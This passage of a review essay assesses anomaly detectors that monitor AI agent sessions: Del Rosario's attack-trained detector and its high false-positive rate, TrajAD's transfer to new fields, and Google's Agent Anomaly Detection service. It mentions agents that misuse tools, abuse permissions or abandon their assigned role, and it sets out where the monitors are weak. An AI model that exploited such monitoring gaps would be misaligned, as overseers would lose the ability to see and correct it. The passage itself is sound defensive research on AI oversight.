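Zavrak also cites a false-positive rate of 66.7 per cent from an earlier study, *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026). That study used agent logs in OpenTelemetry, a common format for recording what software does. The rate is based on 15 benign logs and is not evidence about anomaly detection in general.

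Del Rosario's detector is a fine-tuned language model with eight billion parameters. Zavrak's comparison of earlier systems wrongly lists it as a tree-based classifier and Trajectory Guard as a set of rules. Del Rosario estimates that about 90 per cent of the training data concerned attacks, so the detector was nearly the opposite of one trained only on benign activity.

The model classified ten of the 15 benign logs as malicious and the other five as suspicious. If "suspicious" counts as an alert, the false-positive rate was 100 per cent. When an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, the model classified this as data theft. A longer prompt that explained that most business activity is harmless and gave examples changed none of the scores.

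With 15 logs, a measured rate of 66.7 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 38 to 88 per cent. The logs also involved no change over time. The study is a useful warning about training a detector mostly on attacks, but it provides no evidence on how benign-only detectors respond to shift.

#### A supervised detector that transferred well

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result on unfamiliar work. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on more than 60,000 agent sessions, half of them normal and half with planted faults. In some of the faulty sessions, the agent made an error that caused the task to fail. In others, it repeated itself without making progress, or carried on when the task was finished or impossible.

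On new sessions of familiar kinds, TrajAD had a precision of 82.9 per cent and a recall of 82.5 per cent. If both figures refer to faulty sessions, its false-positive rate was about 17 per cent. It was therefore no more suitable than LumiMAS for monitoring a large fleet on its own.

Liu and colleagues then trained a version on four of the five fields (mathematics, reasoning, coding and web browsing) and tested it on the fifth, agents acting in simulated physical surroundings. Its F1 was 83.1 per cent, compared with 83.8 per cent for the version trained on all five. It found the exact step that went wrong in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent for the five-field version.

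This is a much smaller drop than Zavrak found on new tasks. One reason may be that a loop or a needless step looks similar in any field, so a detector trained on labelled examples can learn the fault itself. A benign-only detector learns only what normal work looks like, and that changes from one field to the next. The faults may also have been unusually easy to recognise in new fields, because Liu and colleagues used the same procedure to create them in every field.

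### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Companies have begun to sell this kind of monitoring before researchers have settled how well it handles distribution shift. In September 2026, Google offered selected customers a preview of Agent Anomaly Detection, a service for agents on its cloud platform. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. The first uses statistical methods and small machine-learning models to flag unusual sessions, the second assesses whether those sessions are a threat and explains why, and the third examines individual tool calls. The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it does not slow the agent down.

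The service checks for tool misuse, permission abuse, runaway loops, agents that abandon their assigned role and excessive use of computing resources. Customers must record the full text of prompts and responses, so the second layer has the user's request, which a detector of tool calls alone would lack.

*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The calls cause no errors and break no explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual. The sequence of calls would be the same whether the user was doing a stocktake or copying the catalogue for a competitor.

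Google's overview gives no false-positive rate, recall or precision. It also does not explain whether the first layer learns from benign sessions alone, how often Google updates it, or what happens when a customer changes an agent's model or tools. The design resembles a sensitive detector followed by a more careful reviewer, so a shift might first raise the cost of running the second layer rather than the number of alerts.

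According to Pogorelec, Google is working on a way for customers to write their own detection rules and check them against past traffic. Customers could measure false alarms in a similar way if they had reviewed sessions from before and after a change to an agent and ran the same detector on both without adjusting it.
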